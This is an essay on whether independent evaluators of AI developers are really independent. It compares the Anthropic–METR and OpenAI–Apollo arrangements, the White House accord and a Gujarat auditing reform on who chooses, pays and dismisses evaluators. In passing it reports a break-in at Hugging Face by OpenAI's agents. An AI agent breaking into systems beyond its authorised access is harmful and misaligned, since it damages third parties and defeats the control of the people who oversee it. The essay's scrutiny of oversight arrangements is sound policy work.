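Even limited redactions can remove important evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report stated that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were missing, so readers at least knew about the gap.

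UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors permanently in large banks. The comparison describes the researchers' access better than their appointment, because regulators choose the bank inspectors, while Anthropic itself chose METR.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. Thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms under which OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell the public if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards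 Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo can interview and in many cases approves the members of the evaluation teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls well short of Altman's promise, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. An evaluator that may later sell itself to the developer has a much larger conflict of interest than a rater who may later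 take a job there. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods.

Short visits also limit what outsiders can learn. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents had only six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

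Six companies signed the voluntary White House accord in September. Each promises to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator and to have a board committee receive the reports. Kumari explains in *US AI accord* that the agreement does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) set no rules for who pays the auditor or who can dismiss it.

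| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Plant | Plant | Auditor reports to plant and regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Not the plant | Auditor reports to plant and regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not reported | Not reported | METR, subject to limited redactions |
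| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Apollo, subject to redactions and limits on using interviews |
| White House accord | No government appointment | Left open | Left open | Left open; a board committee receives reports |

Press accounts of the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements describe access and publication rights in some detail, but not the fees or who can end an engagement early. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. This standard is useful, but outsiders need to see the funding and termination terms to judge whether an evaluator meets it. Both companies could publish those terms without revealing anything about their models.

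Developers could go further by paying into a shared fund and letting an outside body choose the evaluators. Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified groups, but the body could at least prevent a developer from dropping an evaluator after a bad report. This arrangement would also need someone to act on the findings, as the regulator did in Gujarat. Under the accord, a committee of the developer's own board has that job.

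Illinois's SB 315 is due to require audits from 2028. Gujarat also required audits, but auditors still filed false reports for the plants that hired them. Requiring audits will do little to make auditors independent if developers can freely choose, pay and replace them.
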